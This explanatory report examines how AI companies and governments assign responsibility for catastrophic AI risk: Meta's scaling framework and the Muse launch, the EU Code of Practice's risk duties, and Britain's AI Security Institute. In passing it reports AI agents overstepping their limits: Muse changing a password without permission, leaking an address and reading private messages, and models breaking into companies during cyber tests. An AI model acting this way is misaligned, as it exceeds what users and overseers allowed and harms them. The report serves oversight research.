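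In May 2025, NPR reported a larger change. For years, product teams could not launch a new feature until Meta's privacy and integrity reviewers had approved it. According to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them. It could ask for a human review, but would no longer get one by default. The plan covered updates to Instagram and WhatsApp, and Meta was considering it for sensitive areas including AI safety and risks to young people.

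Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions, use human experts for new and complicated questions, and audit the system's decisions. NPR also reported an exception for the European Union, where Meta's Irish office would continue to oversee products and user data.

An automated check can review every small change the same day, which spares human reviewers a queue of trivial changes like the queue at the invented company. But the product team fills in the questionnaire, so a manager at Facebook who didn't know what was happening in Myanmar could have answered every question honestly and got permission to launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company judges them on other things.

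### Who decides on catastrophic risk

In June 2025 Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge as chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025). The next month Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for AI models. The company has its own rules on catastrophic risk. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the second version of those rules on 8 April, along with a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark.

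Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Evaluators first test a model without its safeguards. The chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk then assign it one of three levels:

| Level before safeguards | What the model could do | What Meta has to do |
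|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe | May release it |
| High | Could substantially contribute to one if released | Must reduce the risk to moderate before release |
| Critical | Could contribute to one during development, or uniquely enable one after release in a way Meta can't prevent | Must also bring the risk within acceptable levels to continue development |

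After adding safeguards, staff assess the remaining risk. Research or product teams and, where needed, reviewers from other disciplines read the assessment. The chief AI officer, Wang, "or" the director may then approve the model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Another passage requires the chief AI officer's approval for deployment, so the director probably can't release a model over Wang's objection. It is less clear whether Wang could release one over the director's objection, but he supervises the director.

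Meta's official biography of Alexandr Wang confirms that he leads the labs that build the models. Like Glaese at OpenAI, he is responsible for both advancing the models and judging their danger, but his power to approve a release is more explicit. Meta's framework refers to "Lines of Defense", a version of the three lines model, yet the executive who takes the risk also decides whether it is acceptable. Internal governance staff review risk practices periodically, and the board oversees compliance.

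The director has one useful protection, a requirement that the chief AI officer provide enough staff, money and computing power for the best available risk assessment. But the chief AI officer also decides what is enough, so a director who runs short of computing power will have to appeal to the executive who assigned it.

Meta also planned a channel for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. All reports ultimately go to the governance staff, the director and the chief AI officer, Wang, even if the complaint is that Wang approved something too dangerous. At Anthropic, by contrast, a complaint about the responsible officer also goes to a board member.

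Meta has applied the framework to Muse Spark Contemplating, a version of Muse Spark. It reported that tests could not rule out high chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and that the risk after safeguards was moderate or lower. That lower rating assumed people would use the model through a chat window.

The framework lists large-scale fraud as a threat, with AI choosing victims, writing to them and moving the money. Meta's social media staff could help with this because they see scams on Facebook and WhatsApp every day. But the framework covers only sudden or irreparable harms and leaves gradual ones to Meta's other safety processes. A harm like the hatred in Myanmar, which spread over several years before the worst violence, might well fall to the product reviews that Meta has been automating.

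### The delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) correctly describes Muse as a personal agent, an assistant that can use apps and accounts on a person's behalf. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls it a model, but the model is Muse Spark, which Meta had released in April.

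According to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*, Meta had a version of its AI agent that it could have released by about April. During tests with employees, the agent sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy things from fraudulent websites. Meta delayed the release and spent months on the safety features, so the people who found these problems evidently had some influence.

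Three people with knowledge of the meeting said that in August Zuckerberg talked to Wang and Nat Friedman, the head of AI products, about Instinct, a 14-person startup whose agent was becoming popular. He said that Muse was ready despite the risks. Wang and Friedman knew about recent test failures, including one in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta launched Muse on 8 September. A spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct was the reason for the launch and pointed to the months of delay.

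After the launch, Muse gave a user's address to a seller without permission and read another user's private messages. These privacy failures were far from catastrophic, and Muse had 1.8 million daily users within weeks, so a reasonable executive might have accepted the risk. The case is relevant to placement because the warning reached the top of the company, and nobody other than Zuckerberg seems to have been able to prolong the delay.

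Meta had also hired the staff of Virtue AI, a security startup, that June, and two of its three founders were to report to Friedman, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. The third was to report to the head of a research lab. Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, reports that Meta was letting the group go four months later and blamed a clash of working styles. Nothing public suggests that the group objected to the launch of Muse. The two founders assigned to Friedman were experts on agent security and would have been reporting to an executive who was about to ship an agent. Meta lost whatever they had learned about it.

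### A Meta model hacks another company

On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during a cybersecurity test. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the other company's internal systems. Google has not admitted to Gemini going that far. Irregular again ran the test, and a Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access.

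According to Irregular's dates, Meta told the public within about two weeks of the firm's warning, while Google took about seven weeks. But Meta was confirming a story that The Information had already reported (Fortune, 2026), and it might have waited longer without the leak.

Like Google's launch reviews, the framework's approval rules apply only to releases, so they don't cover a contractor's test. In a letter about the incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations like Irregular's "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

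Two months later Meta released Muse Wonder, which the testing company Vals ranked first on cybersecurity tasks, according to *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) mentions standards in a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", apparently the successor to the April document, but does not explain whether Wang still makes the final decision. Meta promised a full report with additional safety evaluations "soon", so customers would already be using the model by the time outside experts could question Meta's judgement of its hacking skills.

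## The EU Code of Practice and the separation of risk duties

Meta's framework takes the phrase "Lines of Defense" from professional risk managers. Banks that use the phrase try to separate the people who take risks from those who assess them. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that applies a similar division to developers of the most advanced AI models.

### Three lines of responsibility

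In the three lines model, the first line is the people who make and sell a product, who also manage its risks. The second line is specialists such as risk officers and compliance lawyers, who both help the product's managers and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two lines' work on risk and reports to the board of directors. At the invented company with four products, the head of the coding tool would be responsible for managing the risk that hackers use it, a risk officer would question her figures, and an auditor would check whether the risk officer's questions were adequate.

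Nobody is sure where the model came from. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in a report by Britain's financial regulator or a paper by Roman Kräussl. The model became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when regulators started recommending it. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. The share among all companies is presumably lower, because organisations that employ internal auditors already have a third line.

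The model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The audits may have made the units safer, or they may only have reassured the managers.

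Critics of the model make several complaints, most of which resemble problems at the AI companies. Specialists who work alongside profit-seeking staff can come to share those colleagues' attitude to risk. They may lack the skill to challenge an expert, or fail to realise that they see only what the expert chooses to show them. Dividing responsibility can also lead everyone to assume that someone else is watching, as may have happened when Gemini broke into three companies during a test.

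### Schuett's plan for AI developers

Schuett would make research leads and product managers, the first line, responsible for the risks of their own projects, under a single executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientist. He advises against splitting the final responsibility between several executives. A chief risk officer would lead the second line, the specialists who monitor and support the first. Lawyers would belong in the second line if they only advise, but in the first if they are responsible for ensuring that the company complies. By the same test, Anthropic's threat investigators belong in the first line because they close accounts themselves. Evaluators who only report what a model can do seem to belong in the second.

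Schuett thinks companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, which rarely think of themselves as risk managers. He would rather large companies expand their existing risk departments. People who know how to challenge a manager would then review AI risk, but they mostly worry about lawsuits and reputation and would have to learn to tell an alarming virology result from a harmless one. OpenAI and Anthropic instead built new teams of technical experts.

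For the third line, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a department that is independent of management. Directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they oversee. The head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of a risk. Auditors might ask why the evaluators left out a test, sit in when researchers discuss an awkward result, or check whether the company keeps the commitments in its safety framework.

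Anthropic's October 2024 review of the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows what internal auditors might find. The company admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some evaluations without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. It concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. The delay hardly matters, but a weak test can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic both ran the tests and judged how much the omission mattered, whereas internal auditors would have given the board a second opinion.

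Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive complaints from whistleblowers, although he concedes that this is not typically part of their job. An engineer who thinks a release is unsafe could then go to someone who has direct access to the board and doesn't report to the head of research. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 might have benefited from an internal audit department.

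Schuett concedes that internal audit has three limits. It can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and auditors who found flaws in that work might have added weeks or months. Senior managers may also compromise the auditors' independence through informal influence, so a company still needs outside auditors. Finally, the results depend on skilled people, few of whom know both auditing and AI. Schuett thinks the benefits outweigh these problems, and that companies can reduce them by planning ahead.

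Capture seems the hardest of these to plan for, because auditors who answer to the board have no more power than the board does. Schuett mentions the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. He isn't sure that internal audit would have changed the outcome. Better information might have helped the directors make their case, but Altman returned and several of them lost their seats.

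### Building an audit department

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers the practical choices, starting with what to audit. Auditors can examine the model itself, for instance by checking whether a test for dangerous abilities measures what it is meant to. This work can delay a release, and its findings go out of date quickly because users keep discovering new jailbreaks. Auditors can also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, logs and incident response, or the company's governance, meaning who makes decisions and whether warnings reach those people.

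Governance audits are the cheapest, but a company can pass one despite technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had written risk registers and incident-response policies but left known software flaws unpatched. Hackers exploited those flaws in 2017. An auditor who checked how a contractor isolated its tests might have noticed the open internet connection before the accidental break-ins of 2026.

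A company can use its own staff as auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know how the company works and can review confidential information without it leaving the company, but outsiders may suspect them of being lenient with colleagues. An outside firm looks more independent, although it might also sell the company consultancy or software. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who brings in specialists as needed. Companies can change the mix as they grow. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 but did most of it in-house by 2024.

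Timing the audits is harder, because companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, but according to the paper a major AI model comes out roughly every 110 days. A finding could be three models out of date by the next audit. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or up to about half the time between releases. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual audits for governance and more frequent ones where the technology changes fastest.

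The paper treats governance as the most stable of the three subjects, which looks doubtful after 2026. OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in July of that year, so an auditor who had mapped its reporting lines in June would have had to start again. The paper compares its options by reasoning and by analogy with other industries, so it can't show which arrangement has worked best at an AI developer.

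### The four duties in Measure 8.1

The EU's AI Act, its main law on AI, places special obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It calls the large-scale dangers specific to these models systemic risks. The Code of Practice explains one way to meet the obligations, and its Safety and Security chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting said they expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

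Measure 8.1 divides the management of systemic risk into four duties and offers lighter terms for small and mid-sized firms:

| Duty | Who should hold it | Lighter terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body such as a council | One board member may hold it |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development, with managers under them | None |
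| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research, product development or similar work | An executive holds it; the text doesn't repeat the ban on running research |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with an audit department or its equivalent and outside help as appropriate | The supervisory board periodically assesses the company's risk management itself |

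Ownership, support and assurance correspond closely to the three lines, with the board above them. Under the Code, the people who build models should manage the risks they create, so risk analysis can sit in the product line. But the Code adds an executive who monitors them and is not responsible for the product.

The executive in that role supports and monitors the company's risk management, including by conducting risk assessments. The measure doesn't give this executive a veto over releases, so a company could follow it exactly and still release a model over the executive's objections. Those objections would at least come from someone senior rather than from an analyst several levels below the decision.

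A company that meets all four conditions is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. It can also fulfil the measure in other ways, as long as it defines the duties clearly and assigns them across its organisation in a way that suits its structure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a broader benefit, which is that regulators will treat adherence to the Code as a sign of compliance with the AI Act. According to the text that the European Commission (2025) published, however, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

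The executives who own the risk must also manage the response to serious incidents. Under a separate measure, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If the attack on Hugging Face had fallen under this rule, OpenAI's five days would have started only when it recognised the agents as its own, about a week after the attack.

### Resources and culture

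Measure 8.2 requires a company's management bodies to oversee the resources given to people with risk duties, including staff, money, computing power and access to information. The resources must be appropriate to the risk, but the measure gives no figures. If the Code had existed in 2024, the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team could have cited it when they ran short of computing power. But "appropriate" is less precise than the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised the team, so they would still have had to argue about what it meant.

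Access to information may be more useful to risk officers than money, because even a well-funded officer can do little to check a test whose logs she isn't allowed to read.

Measure 8.3 asks for a healthy risk culture. Its examples include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risks, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. Companies don't have to meet every example, and employees who are comfortable raising concerns can still be badly informed. Still, a survey would be a fair test of the claim that OpenAI's dismissals left the dismissed employees' colleagues afraid to speak.

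Another example is that a company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. METR is a private nonprofit, so this example apparently doesn't cover an employee who spoke only to its evaluators. Tomek Korbak was in that situation, by his own account of his dismissal. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, to open its own channel for whistleblowers.

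### Who holds the duties in public documents

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories must explain in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibility for systemic risk. They must send the full framework to the AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. An omission from a public document therefore does not prove a breach, because the confidential version may include the missing information.

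The relevant document for OpenAI is its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. The company describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The entries for Google and xAI in the table below rely on a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. These entries describe documents from 2025 or earlier, and Google has since revised its framework.

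| Company and document | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | No executive named | No executive named | Nobody named |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development and release | Responsible Scaling Officer | An outside firm checks procedures about once a year |
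| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (versions 2.0 and 3.0) | Internal councils approve response plans | No executive listed | AGI Safety Council reviews how the framework is working | Auditing appears only as an example of a safeguard |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Nobody identified | "Risk owners" for identified risks | Nobody identified | No mention of audits |

Microsoft is missing from the comparison. Parts of its 2023 structure fit the Code quite well, since it had risk owners in its product groups and a separate central office. Schuett lists it among the large technology companies that seem to have internal audit departments. However, the executive in charge of AI also co-chaired the council that settled difficult questions.

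Anthropic names the most people, but its Responsible Scaling Officer appears in two columns. Under the Code, other executives would make, or at least share, the decision to release a model, and the monitor would be free to criticise them.

OpenAI made the unusual choice of having the directors of its Irish company oversee compliance in the EU. This makes sense because the company is the legal provider of OpenAI's models there. The directors could presumably refuse to put a model on the European market. But the company is a subsidiary, and the people who train and test the models work for its parent. The public framework doesn't specify how much the Irish directors learn about a model before its release, or whether they could halt an experiment in California.

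Material changes to the framework also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the Preparedness Framework, that committee can reverse management's decisions, which gives it more direct power than the Irish board appears to have.

The Frontier Governance Framework names some posts, but only to list who may propose changes to it. They include the head of preparedness, the head of safety systems, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. Within three months, the head of safety systems had left and the head of preparedness had reportedly moved to a narrower job. OpenAI promises to publish justifications for important updates within 30 days, but it is debatable whether a change of this kind counts as an important update.

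A company can make its public documents clearer without signing the Code. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute complained that it couldn't tell who belonged to the leadership team that approved Meta's models. Meta had never signed the Code, but the framework it published in April 2026 named the posts on that team. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model text for companies that don't yet have a framework, and it includes a section on who is responsible for risk.

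### A joint head of research and safety

Mia Glaese took charge of both research and safety at OpenAI in July 2026. She would fit the Code's description of a risk owner because she runs the work that creates the risk. For the same reason, she could not hold the duty of support and monitoring if OpenAI wanted to rely on the presumption.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety who reports to her, looks like a better candidate because she doesn't run research. But the Code reserves the role for a member of the company's executive management body, and a department head who reports to a vice-president may not be one. Jain would also have to monitor her own boss. Read literally, the Code allows this, because it stops the monitor from running research but not from working for someone who does. However, under its own terms the Code must also be interpreted by its purpose, which would be badly served by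 a monitor whose promotion depends on the person she monitors.

OpenAI could instead give the duty to its general counsel or chief compliance officer. Either would be freer to object but would know less about the models, and would depend on Jain's analysts to identify problems. OpenAI could also choose an executive at its Irish subsidiary, which could satisfy the Code's wording without resolving the conflict at headquarters.

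Anthropic may face a similar problem. If Jared Kaplan is still both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic would need to appoint someone else to support and monitor its risk management before it could rely on the presumption. Because the presumption is optional, either company could argue for a different arrangement, perhaps on the grounds that a research leader understands the models best and can stop dangerous work fastest.

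That is a good argument for making the research leader a risk owner, but it doesn't justify having nobody outside research check the result. Involving a separate executive adds a meeting and perhaps a few days' delay, which seems minor for a release that the company has spent months preparing. In an emergency, the owner could still act first and explain afterwards.

### What American states require

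California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they try to prevent risks to public safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic endorsed the law partly because it lets developers choose their own safety measures. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

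California requires companies to describe the internal governance that makes their framework work, but it doesn't divide risk duties as Measure 8.1 does or require an outside audit. A developer could comply while putting one executive in charge of both research and safety, as long as it published that arrangement. OpenAI's framework reflects this difference. For California, it only assigns responsibility to an operating company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, while for Europe it also specifies a board.

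New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly relies on published safety protocols and reports of incidents.

### Who checks the companies

The AI Act's obligations for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the office has accepted OpenAI's division of duties or asked for a different one. CSET regretted that the Code gives the public so little to examine.

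The AI Office also had few staff to do the examining. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They praised the existing staff but warned that urgent deadlines took up their time, so it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier of AI development". They proposed a dedicated foresight unit to do this. They cited Britain's AI Security Institute as an example of how to recruit the necessary experts, because it had hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it had no regulation to enforce.

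## The United Kingdom: one technical institute inside a ministry

Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, test AI models, often before release, and tell ministers what they find. Britain has no law or regulator specifically for the most advanced models. Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the science ministry, which also promoted the AI industry. A new prime minister, Andy Burnham, then abolished the ministry and moved the institute into his own office.

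### From taskforce to security institute

In November 2023 the government turned its temporary Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The taskforce had three main jobs: researching safety, finding uses for AI in public services, and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. Only the first went to the institute, while policy officials in the ministry kept the other two, according to Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023). This separated safety research from the promotion of AI, though the same secretary of state was in charge of both.

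Peter Kyle, who then held that post, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which does research with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

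The UK government press release about the new name also quoted Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who hoped Claude could help government agencies improve public services and promised to keep working with the institute. A tester who found a serious fault in Claude would therefore have been criticising a company that ministers hoped to work with.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected instead to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI. It argued that weaknesses in AI models could themselves endanger national security.

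### Money, people and legal footing

The institute is well funded for a body of its kind. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its American counterpart's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British figure, which implies that AISI receives about $80 million. The latest Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government announced this as a single sum, so the institute's share is unclear.

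Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell direct the AI Security Institute. It pays less than AI companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government. Adam Beaumont, an earlier interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The institute has listed its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as the Prime Minister's AI adviser, which gave it a personal link to the Prime Minister.

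Ministers created, renamed and moved the institute within three years without an Act of Parliament. No statute protects it, so a future government could close it the same way.

### Next door to the promoters

The move separated the institute from some of the people who promote AI but placed it alongside others. In the science ministry, which was known as DSIT, it had shared a secretary of state with the Sovereign AI Unit, which DSIT said was backed by up to £500 million. That unit went to the new business department. But the Prime Minister's office also houses a new AI Taskforce, which is meant to spread AI through public services and increase economic growth. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, as the taskforce's chair, reporting directly to Burnham.

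Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the taskforce and attends cabinet. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reports that he holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. If the institute found a dangerous flaw in a model that the taskforce wanted to put into hospitals, the institute's findings and the taskforce's complaints could both reach him. He could settle the matter quickly, but he would also have the taskforce's programme to defend.

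Reorganising also had drawbacks. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko warned that a new organisation takes 12 months to settle, about the time it takes for three generations of frontier models to appear, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, saw little reason to dismantle the ministry and expected uncertainty for civil servants and research bodies. On 30 November the technical institute's website still described it as part of the abolished ministry, though the site may just have been out of date.

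### Who acts on a finding

AISI has no chatbot customers, so it cannot start from a suspicious account as Anthropic's investigators do. It depends on other parts of government to learn what real attackers want. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites an October speech by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attacks and biological weapons. The institute can test whether a model would help with any of these.

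The institute also needs others to act on its results. The obvious partners are the Home Office for crime and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for cyberattacks. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, and UK Parliament records describe it as the national technical authority on the subject. It can tell businesses and public bodies how to protect themselves, and they are more likely to recognise its name than the institute's.

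The Central AI Risk Function, a small policy unit that the science ministry set up in 2023, had a broader job. The institute was to supply it with current information from the frontier of AI development. A unit like this can compare AI with other dangers and work out which department should respond. A minister later told the Lords where parts of the old ministry would go. According to Computer Weekly, she mentioned the institute, the research funding agency, the digital service and the Sovereign AI Unit, but not the risk function. If nobody has taken over the function's work, the institute has lost its route to departments that have no technical partnership with it.

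A finding could in principle also change the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies worth planning for. That would help a hospital decide what to prepare for over several years, but it would come much too late to affect the release of a model due out next week.

### GPT-6.2 Astra, from test to advice

In late 2026 the institute gave GPT-6.2 Astra, a new OpenAI model, its hardest cyber test. Staff had expected to use the test for several months. The model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes with $50 of computing, using attack methods the institute had never seen in its tests. These details come from TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

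Burnham received the findings before he spoke to a parliamentary committee about AI on Monday 30 November. The institute published them the next day, and the NCSC warned that some British business networks might now be at risk. The NCSC advised organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, disconnect anything that didn't need the internet, take old systems offline and rehearse their response to an attack. Peter Haigh, one of its senior technologists, said the advice wasn't new but had become urgent.

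By then the model had been on sale for two weeks. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, so the institute may have known some or all of the result before the launch. The public version had safeguards that the tested one lacked, and a customer could not simply have repeated the attack. Even so, businesses that might have wanted to disconnect an old server before the launch only heard about the danger afterwards.

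The finding spread quickly within government because the institute could tell the Prime Minister and the NCSC could tell everyone else. But all the advice was for possible victims. OpenAI had chosen the safeguards and the release date, and no British official could have forced the company to delay the release.

### A letter to the Prime Minister

The institute also warned Burnham about AI in general in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), published on 30 November. The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They thought the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes them as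 saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham read their conclusion aloud to the parliamentary committee. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Few heads of government have responded so promptly and publicly to a warning from analysts.

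A cyberattack the week before had also influenced Burnham. It had disabled many of the welfare ministry's online services, and he believed that the attackers had used AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the *Financial Times* as calling AI a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office in July. The institute moved into his office that month, so four months close to the Prime Minister had not been enough by themselves to make AI a priority.

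10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter so that the public could read it. The letter's authors work for him as prime minister, so he could presumably have left it unpublished if he had found it embarrassing.

### Access that depends on others

Companies give AISI their models voluntarily. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although American testers had received it. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had not given the institute early access. De Zoete told the chair of a Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

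Three weeks later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Trump administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Narayan for the reversal.

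Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. It was probably longer for Anthropic's models, because Anthropic had already refused the institute access to Mythos 5.1. LBC also attributes that refusal to the White House's request, but Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave no explanation.

The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without asking permission, because anyone can download them. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills about as good as those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If American companies permanently denied the institute access to their closed models, it could still study similar abilities about half a year later, but by then criminals could also download models with those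 abilities. Early access is valuable mostly because it gives the institute those months of warning, and the warning period is getting shorter.

### The tester's own tests

In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions in its own tests. It deserves some credit for disclosing this, given how long Google kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins. But the danger is inherent in this kind of testing, as Irregular's tests had already shown.

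Someone other than the people running a test should therefore check its containment. The NCSC has the skills to inspect the institute's networks, but it also uses the test results and may not want to slow the work down. A separate regulator would be more independent. Britain's debate about regulation has mostly concerned companies, and a law that covered only developers would leave the institute to oversee the government's own experiments.

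### Should Britain have a regulator?

On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a single regulator "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). A few weeks later the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

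The Commons business committee made a more detailed proposal on 18 November. It called for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Developers had told the committee's members that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has met that threshold.

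| Task | Now | Under the committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the acceptable risk | Each developer | Ministers, accountable to Parliament |
| Testing models | AISI, if the developer agrees | AISI advises ministers; the regulator can require independent verification |
| Reporting incidents | Voluntary | Mandatory, including near misses |
| Stopping risky training or a release | The developer | The regulator can pause, delay or prohibit it |

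This would keep the evaluators separate from the people who enforce the rules. A company has more reason to show a flaw to a research partner than to an official who can ban its product, so companies might be less candid with AISI if it became the regulator. Engineers who joined to do research might also leave if they had to spend their time on enforcement. But a regulator with no evaluators of its own would depend on AISI for evidence, and the two could disagree about what to test first.

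Parliament could also pass a law that guarantees AISI a budget and the right to publish findings without a minister's approval, without giving it power over companies. That would address the worry about the taskforce next door better than another move between departments. It might also distance the institute from the Prime Minister, who currently gets its results before anyone else.

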